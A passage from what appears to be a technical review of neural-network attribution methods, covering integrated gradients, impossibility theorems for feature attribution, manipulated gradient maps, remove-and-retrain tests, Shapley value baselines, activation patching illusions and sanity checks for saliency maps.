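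Miglani and colleagues then replaced pixels with zeros, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring, and measured the difference between the two drops in output. Scores from the rising part alone best separated important pixels from unimportant ones (0.284, against 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the flat part). They recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the map. In the intermediate images, the output is sensitive to the pixels with cancelling scores, so those scores aren't calculation errors. But they are little help in identifying which pixels raised the output from its baseline level.

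Later methods try to reduce this noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, choose the path according to the gradients along it. Walker and colleagues keep the straight path but multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point. On 5,000 photographs with the ResNet-101 classifier, this raised the pixel-insertion score from 0.498 to 0.592 and lowered the pixel-deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.181 to 0.108.

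That is a clear improvement in ranking, but the scores no longer measure changes in the output. Their total is the average of the squared rate of change along the path. For M(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the rate is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the total is 2 even though M rises by only 1. Walker and colleagues argue that their method is complete whenever the output never decreases along the path, but this function is a counterexample. Doubling M also quadruples the scores.

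### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. For some questions about how a model behaves near an input, integrated gradients and many other methods can do no better than guessing. The result applies to any method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the output minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average if the baseline is a distribution.
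- **Linearity.** If M is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is what the method would give for that feature's function alone.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, also has both properties. Together they determine the scores for every model that is a sum of single-feature functions. Linearity lets us consider f₁ on its own, and completeness then requires its score to be f₁(x₁) − f₁(x′₁), or the corresponding difference from an average, regardless of the shape of f₁ in between.

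Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether raising x slightly would raise or lower M. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. They add a decision rule's success rate on the worst-case model where M would rise to its success rate on the worst-case model where M would fall. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. They prove that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can exceed 1.

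Three functions show why. Each is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the original input x = 1, and continues in the same direction just beyond x = 1.

| Shape of M between x = 0 and x = 1 | Integrated gradients | Fall in M from setting x to 0 | Slope at x = 1 | Effect of adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
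| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three have the same score, so any rule must treat them alike. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about the first function with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1.

The proof generalises this trick. Given any two behaviours near the input, one can adjust the functions further away until their scores match. The proof assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with the adjustment needed elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input, since otherwise the adjustment would change the behaviour being tested.

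The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. In the table, it correctly distinguishes all three functions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds in general when the changes of interest are small enough. If the slope is g and can't change by more than β per unit, the gradient predicts the right direction for any change smaller than 2|g|/β. Günther and colleagues' theorem about gradients also depends on such a limit. They cite Bilodeau and colleagues in support of a broader conjecture that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every input.

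### How much do the theorems rule out?

The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem also covers only local questions, about small changes near the input. The scores in the table correctly give the effect of setting x to 0, and the scores for the additive models in the proof likewise equal the effect of swapping in the baseline value. For these models, the theorem shows that the effect of one intervention doesn't determine the effect of another. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants to know the effect of the baseline swap. Interaction between features is a stronger reason for them to be careful, because it makes the scores differ even from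 the effect of that swap.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models in a simple class. Their proof assumes, without saying so, that the baseline's average is zero, and the fraction depends heavily on the class. For example, functions of the form M = ax + bx², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, have a score of a + b and a slope of a + 2b. If a and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the score and slope have different signs for only about 10% of the functions.

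Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested the methods on 20 examples, using two practical tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding how to change a feature to get a better output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to do. The second was identifying spurious features, which the model should not rely on. On tabular data, plain gradients could beat integrated gradients. On images, every method was close to chance.

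The tabular result would make sense if the changes were small enough for the local slope to predict their effects well. The image result needs an explanation other than the theorem, because the plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover, also failed. The slope may have changed too much over the distances tested. The experiments used only twenty examples per dataset, but they at least show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions.

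One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive, shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction, and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring parts of language models, is neither complete nor linear. But avoiding the theorem doesn't by itself make a method accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. They prove that this works, but their guarantee requires about 20,000 runs for a model with 10 features. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 backward passes to score every feature, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. But running the model twice gives the exact effect of a single stated intervention, such as replacing one region with grey,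 and takes less computation than the scores.

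## What if the change takes the network outside its ordinary data?

A classifier's training data may contain no grey squares, so replacing part of a photograph with grey may reveal little about how the classifier handles ordinary photographs. Gradients raise a similar concern, because the derivative with respect to one pixel describes changing that pixel while its neighbours stay the same, which rarely happens in real photographs.

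A gradient can describe a network correctly but depend mostly on changes that real inputs never undergo. A separate problem arises in experiments that delete pixels or overwrite a component. They can measure the effect of that change exactly, but the change may put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs.

### Altering a network to get a chosen gradient map

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

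logit = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income.

The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. Now suppose that every applicant pays exactly 40% of their income in tax, and the bank adds taxes as a third input. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing a single decision:

logit = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

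Gender now has by far the smallest derivative. The table shows how three changes affect the logit.

| Change to the inputs | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from −1 to 1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Income up by 1, taxes unchanged | +0.1 | +400.1 |
| Income up by 1, taxes up by 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Both models are linear, so multiplying the gradient by the change in input gives every figure exactly. The altered gradient is also correct, since raising the income input alone would raise the logit by 400.1. But it would be wrong to conclude from comparing the derivatives that income and taxes, not gender, decide real applications. Both models give the same answer for any specific change that real applicants could show, such as a different gender or a higher income with the tax to match.

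The trick also works on nonlinear models. Anders and colleagues assume that real inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional space (with one dimension per pixel, say). They prove that for any classifier and almost any target map, another classifier has the same outputs everywhere on that surface and a gradient map close to the target. This is possible because the outputs on real data determine only the slopes along the surface, so the slopes in the remaining directions can be changed freely. If no entry in either map is larger than 0.5, the mean squared difference between the maps is at most d/D. For images with 1,000 pixels that vary in only 20 independent ways, this bound is 0.02.

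They also built such networks to classify handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They trained each one to match an existing classifier's outputs while making its gradient map look like the number 42. The maps closely matched the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading maps with the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, offers no protection.

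The proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of real data, because two networks with the same outputs on that surface must have the same slopes along it. After this step, the original and altered networks had similar attribution maps. The surface is hard to find, though, and finding it for the colour photographs took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

Even without deliberate manipulation, ordinary training leaves the network's gradient undetermined in directions that lead away from the data. Anders and colleagues suggest that this is why gradient maps look noisy.

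Changing the image instead of the network can also alter the attribution. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog that gave it the saliency map of a cat, while the class probabilities stayed almost the same. They did this with six attribution methods and four image classifiers. The cause is that, in these networks, the surface of inputs with equal output has large curvature. They prove that moving along this surface can change the gradient's direction by no more than the largest curvature times the distance moved.

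The gradient was correct for both photographs, but it can't be assumed to hold for other photographs that look the same. It is hard to see how such a gradient could predict the effect of a change large enough to notice. Dombrowski and colleagues found that replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the map largely undid the manipulation. But the smoothed map contains the derivatives of a slightly different network, so its stability doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any particular effect.

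### Adding one function to every class score

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a simpler way to change a gradient. A classifier turns its class scores fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each e^(fᵢ) by the sum of e^(fⱼ) over all classes. Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^(g(x)), so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

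Suppose a classifier scores "dog" as x₁ and "cat" as −x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both gives x₁ + 5x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂. The gradient of the "dog" score now makes x₂ look five times as important as x₁, but changing x₂ cannot affect the probability of either label. Unlike the bank's trick, which relied on how real applicants vary, this one leaves the probabilities the same for every possible input.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own. That is right for claims about the predicted label. x₂ still drives the "dog" score, because raising x₂ by 1 raises that score by 5, but it doesn't follow that x₂ drives the prediction. The objection doesn't apply to claims about the difference between two scores, because anything added to both cancels. This is a good reason to explain the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" instead of the logit for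 "Mary" alone.

Class-score gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because ordinary training makes a class score reflect how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained some networks to strengthen that connection and one to weaken it. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, deleted those pixels, and ran an ordinary classifier on the resulting images. Gradients from the strengthened networks identified unimportant pixels better than the classifier's own gradients did. A gradient map from one network can therefore do well in a deletion test on another.

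### Deletion tests and retraining

In a deletion test, a researcher replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, reruns the classifier and measures how far its score or accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the fall could occur because the deleted pixels were informative or because the damaged image is unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

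They showed how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there.

Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

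1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method's score.

By this measure, the plain gradient and integrated gradients were no better than ranking the pixels at random. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking. Both compute maps from many noisy copies of the image; one combines the squares of those maps, and the other takes their variance.

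This result counts against gradients less than it seems to, because ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the original network uses only x₁. A correct attribution ranks x₁ first. ROAR then deletes x₁ and trains a new network, which learns to use x₂ instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundant features are a problem. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

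Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration shows that deleting features can damage a model even when a retrained model doesn't need them. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label. Deleting the other 12 quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy, while retrained models lost none until some of the four were deleted too. All 16 features also shared a noise term roughly ten times as large as the signal, so the original model would have used the 12 to subtract the noise from the four. The early losses, which Hooker and colleagues treat as a flaw in testing without retraining, were therefore real damage to that model. Retraining showed only that the four were enough for a different model.

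ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the deleted region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 28% when they deleted one random rectangle, presumably because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

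Blurring an attribution map can't add any information about the network, but it makes the regions deleted using the map more like solid blocks. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of smearing the map improved it in 74. A better ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network better.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the ambiguity that motivated ROAR. They argue that if a particular trained network's confidence falls when features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. What would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar is a question about a network with different training.

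Suppose someone trains a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a "mask" token. The model never saw that token during this training, so its output for the token depends largely on its random starting weights. If "superb" scores 0.95, the effect of masking it might be −0.05 in one training run, where the mask scores 0.9, and −0.75 in another, where the mask scores 0.2. Each effect is correct for its own network, but people expect an importance score to reflect what the network learned from the data, and these scores mostly reflect the random starting weights.

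Hase and colleagues therefore include inputs with most of their tokens replaced in the training data, so that the network learns to handle them. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. The method suits people who train their own networks, but anyone studying an existing network would have to retrain it, and the explanation would then apply to the retrained network, not the original.

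### Does a causal question require breaking correlations?

The same disagreement appears in the literature on Shapley values, which divide an output among the features. The calculation needs the expected output when only some features are known, so the researcher averages over possible values of the rest. These values could come from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, or only from examples that match them. The two choices give the same result if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, but features in real data rarely are.

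Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for ignoring the correlations between features. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The average output is ½ and the output for the input (1, 1) is 1, so the difference to divide between the features is ½.

- **Ignoring the correlation.** Learning that x₂ is 1 leaves the expected output at ½, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets ½.
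- **Respecting the correlation.** Learning that x₂ is 1 means that x₁ is 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. The features get ¼ each, although the function never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers an algorithm takes as input. In the world, x₁ and x₂ may always go together, but anyone can type in a 1 and a 0. An intervention in Pearl's sense sets one number and leaves the other unchanged, so it must be able to break the correlation. The gradient of f, (1, 0), fits this view because a derivative also holds the other features fixed.

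Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that breaking correlations means running the network on inputs spliced together from different examples. The network wasn't trained on such inputs and may behave erratically on them. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the people in the data. Sex had a Shapley value of zero in the adjusted network when the calculation ignored correlations, but a similar value in both networks when the calculation took them into account.

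Both results can be right. If other features together reveal a person's sex, a network can ignore the sex input and still treat men and women differently. A value of zero supports the claim that changing the sex input alone would make no difference, but not the claim that the network treats men and women alike, which a regulator would probably care more about.

Frye and colleagues say their values measure dependence on the information in a feature. They prove that, for a perfect model, these values show how well each feature predicts the label. On a survey of drug use, the values for one model closely matched those from training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The values are useful, but they mainly describe the data, and any equally accurate model would produce much the same ones. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is about what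 a particular network does with its inputs.

A third approach, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for the real-world effects that changing one feature may have on others. It also separates a feature's direct contribution from its indirect one. At the bank, a raise would also increase the applicant's taxes, so the total effect of one more unit of income is 0.1 in both models, even though the altered model's derivative is 400.1. Calculating this effect requires knowing how the features affect each other, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

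### Zeros, averages or values from another input

Components raise the same choice of replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare the usual options:

| Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes, including any constant part |
| Value from a run with noise added to the input | Whatever the noise disrupts |
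| Average over a set of inputs | What varies across those inputs |
| Value from another input (resampling) | What differs between the two inputs |

Zeros and noise can push a network far from its usual internal values, a point Miller and colleagues take from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Averages and resampled values usually stay closer.

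This choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small by replacing everything outside it with averages, and found that it kept 87% of the gap between the two names' logits. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other settings. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the score. Replacing individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised it, and the median was well over 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Averaging over more sentences also raised the score. Even with all the settings fixed, scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

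It would be natural to ask which setting reveals the true circuit, but there may be no single answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling this connection changes nothing, so by that test it isn't part of the circuit. Setting it to zero destroys the position information and breaks the program, so by that test it is. The connection does a necessary job, but it does the same job on every input. (An attribution method also has to match the ablation used to judge it.)

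In GPT-2, the choice of replacement also determines whether the circuit for the two-name task includes the parts of the model that predict that a name comes next.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers often patch one direction in a component's activations instead of all of its activations, hoping to change only one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can create an illusion. It requires one direction that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction that could affect the output but doesn't vary on real inputs.

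Suppose a component holds two numbers, (c, d). The value of c is 1 if the sentence calls for "Mary" and −1 if it calls for "John", but nothing later in the network uses c. The value of d is 0 on every real input, but the output score includes the term 2d. The component is (1, 0) on the original input and (−1, 0) on the contrast input.

- Patching the whole component gives (−1, 0). Because d is still 0, M doesn't change.
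- Patching only the diagonal direction, in which c and d rise together, means giving c + d its contrast value of −1 while leaving c − d at 1. The result is (0, −1), and M falls by 2.

In the second experiment, the patch uses the variation in c to push d to a value it never otherwise takes. The measured effect of −2 is correct for that intervention, but it doesn't show that the patched direction carries the name, or how the network normally chooses one. Patching the whole component reveals the problem here, because it doesn't produce the effect that patching only a part of it does.

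The gradient doesn't reveal this. M has a slope of 0 for c and 2 for d. The patch changes each by −1, so multiplying the gradient by the change predicts exactly −2. The same calculation correctly predicts 0 for the whole component.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's team defined an illusion too broadly, so that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as one. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how the team trained and evaluated the directions. Their reply affects how often researchers should suspect an illusion, but it does not change the arithmetic above, so a successful patch along one direction still needs a further check.

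### Internal values that never occur naturally

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce unnatural internal values. Suppose a component's two numbers always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Only boxes lined up with the axes avoid this problem entirely. Grant and colleagues also measured the values that three popular methods produce in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding a layer from learned features, and patching a trained set of directions. In each case, the altered values were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

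Replacing a component's entire value with the one it took on another sentence avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because the component did take that value. But later layers then receive it alongside values from the original sentence, and that combination may never occur on ordinary data.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a component's value by weights that cancel the change, nothing downstream can respond to it. To show how a departure can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. A positive score means A. One of its units computes

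ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

from a component with four numbers. The component is (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The unit outputs 0 in all four cases. Adding the average difference between the classes to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network changes its answer from B to A entirely because of a unit that is silent on every real input. Someone who saw only the answer would think the patch had reproduced the normal route to A.

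The example also shows that a network can respond to an average differently than it does to any of the values averaged. The average of the two A values is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network gives it a score of 0, which doesn't count as A.

Grant and colleagues constructed all of their harmful cases, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, so it is unclear how often the problem affects results on real language models. They can reduce the departures, though, by training the directions to patch with a penalty for moving away from natural values that represent the same thing. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched values closer to the natural ones without making the method less accurate.

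### Is activation patching the right standard?

Activation patching is the right standard for judging how accurately gradient times change estimates the effect of a specified patch, even when the patch takes the network outside its ordinary data. Both methods use the same original value, replacement and output score, so any difference between their results is an error in the estimate.

Checking a gradient against a patch is a weaker standard for claims about what a network does on ordinary inputs. With the diagonal direction, the gradient and the patch agree perfectly, but both are misleading. They use the same replacement value, so their agreement can't show that the value was sensible.

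Disagreement also doesn't show that the gradient has missed something the network normally does. In Grant and colleagues' network, every unit is off at (0, 0, 1, 0), so the gradient is zero and predicts no effect from the patch that activated the silent unit. This doesn't show that the gradient is reliable, because it also predicts no effect from replacing the component with the genuine A value (1, 0, 1, 0), which raises the score by 0.25.

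A researcher making a claim about ordinary inputs can repeat the patch with values from several real inputs and check whether it activates any units that stay inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched values are from natural ones and testing the patch in different contexts. In an extended version of their network, the same patch produces the answer A in one context and a third class, C, in another context where the network would not normally choose C.

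## What do sanity checks on saliency maps establish?

Sanity checks change the network itself and measure how the saliency map changes, whereas most of the tests so far changed an input or a component and measured the output. If replacing the trained weights with random numbers leaves a map looking the same, the map can hardly explain what the network learned in training. This is a minimal requirement, but some popular methods appeared to fail it.

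### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The parameter test runs as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
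4. Compare each new map with the original one.

A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.

In the data test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They then train a new network on these labels until it gets more than 95% of them right, which it can do only by memorising them. The network does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compare its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

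"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the parameter test to Inception v3, in 17 steps, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. It applies the data test only to the small networks. It compares maps by the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, with and without their signs, and by two measures of visual similarity. One of these, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the averages, spreads and covariance of small patches. A gradient map compared with pure noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

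| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivative for each pixel | Map changes: passes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average gradients, giving a coarse map | Map changes: passes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel values | Outline of the image stays, signs scramble |
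| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals discarded on the way back | Map hardly changes: fails |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes: fails |

In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were almost indistinguishable.

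### Why the outline of the image survives

The outline in a gradient × input map comes from the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially for digits, whose black background scores 0 regardless of the gradient.

Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and two linear models have weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and (1, 4, −3, 2). Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 3, −2) for the first model and (0, 0, −3, 2) for the second, so the maps are identical if the signs are dropped. Each score is exactly how much the model's output falls when that pixel is set to 0. Maps made by actually setting pixels to 0 would therefore look just as similar, so the shared outline isn't a fault in the scores. But nobody can tell by looking at such a map whether it came from a trained network.

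In Inception v3, the rank correlation between attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the signs were kept, but stayed high if they were dropped. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes if the signs are kept.

### The comparison with an edge detector

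An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The output also tends to highlight the object in the picture, so a viewer who expects an explanation will probably mistake the output for one.

A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the network. Suppose a network adds up ReLU(next pixel − this pixel − 0.5) along a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the unit at the jump is on, so the gradient is −1 for the third pixel, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest. The map correctly marks the edge, because the edge is all this network responds to. Adebayo and colleagues show that something similar happens in a random network with one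 convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on, and that pattern changes at edges.

### Why guided backpropagation fails

Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary backward pass except at each ReLU, where it sets any negative gradient to zero. The effect of this rule is easiest to see in a network that does nothing:

M = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

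The terms cancel, so M is 0 for every input and the gradient is (0, 0). At the input (1, 0), all four units are on. Guided backpropagation keeps the two with a positive sign, discards the other two, and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is twice the input. It therefore gives x₁ a score of 2, although no intervention on x₁ could change M.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation reproduces the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters. A unit is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as its image patch, so the average weights of all active units point along the patch. In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative signals from later layers cancel this average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only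 the positive signals, so the average isn't cancelled and the map reproduces the image.

Training changes the guided backpropagation map somewhat, because the first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges and patches without edges drop out. But in VGG-16, a trained ImageNet classifier, Nie and colleagues found that almost any neuron in the first fully connected layer produces much the same map, so it matters little which of these neurons the label depends on. When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a tall fur hat), the plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

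Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in several other methods that alter the backward pass. These include some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. The versions that pass on only positive contributions multiply a chain of matrices with no negative entries. Suppose each layer turns a pair of scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0) for one label and (0, 1) for another, three layers give (14, 13) and (13, 14), so the two labels end up with nearly the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a chain converges to a point where the network's last layers can change only the map's overall scale.

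On 200 images, the methods that converge gave almost identical maps for the correct label and a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT was the only method with an altered backward pass that did not converge. It compares the input with a reference and lets positive and negative signals mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that losing negative signals causes the convergence. Guided backpropagation fails in a slightly different way, because setting negative gradients to zero is not a fixed multiplication, but Sixt and colleagues' results agree with those of Nie and colleagues.

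They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. The original claim that these maps are independent of the model's parameters is therefore too strong. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues got a blurry map when only the first layer was random. Guided backpropagation maps depend on the early filters but very little on the later layers, which distinguish between labels.

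Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the theorem about random networks to a family of rules that discard negative signals. They propose reading the resulting maps as the input information that the model uses for its decision, instead of as scores. That is still a causal claim, and the network above is a counterexample because its map reproduces the input even though its output uses none of the input.

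### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Similar maps from a trained and a random network could have an innocent explanation. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there, so any network that responds to the picture at all will respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, express this as a causal diagram. The task determines both which images the researcher tests and what the trained network has learned, and the images and the network together determine the map. They conclude that the task confounds the comparison, and designed three tasks in which a trained network ought to look somewhere a random one would not:

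- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

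Guided backpropagation passed every time, because its maps from the trained networks differed clearly from its maps from random ones. In the second and third tasks, the maps from the trained networks also highlighted the right object, such as the espresso rather than the baboon.

Replacing a network's weights alters the saliency map a lot for some tasks and very little for others, so a small change on one task can't establish that a method is insensitive to the weights in general. This objection is sound and doesn't need the diagram. "Confounding" seems the wrong word for the problem, because Adebayo and colleagues compared both networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the route from the task through the images to the map.

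The new results are also compatible with the theory. Sixt and colleagues had randomised the later layers separately, but Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, which also differ in their early filters. Their evidence consists mostly of example maps judged by eye.

The result of the parameter test depends on the architecture as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how much each method's maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5 on Faster R-CNN, but both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0. The latter has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and becomes the plain gradient.

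### Pure noise gets a perfect score

Binder and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of the many papers that use the parameter test to rank methods by how much their maps change. A method that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would rank first, because its maps would have no similarity at all. They prove a version of this for SSIM, showing that among maps with given average values and no negative covariance, one with zero covariance has the lowest expected similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, so the plain gradient may score well partly because it is noisy.

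The ranking also differs from the one deletion tests give. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of a thousand images with blurred copies and recorded how far the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

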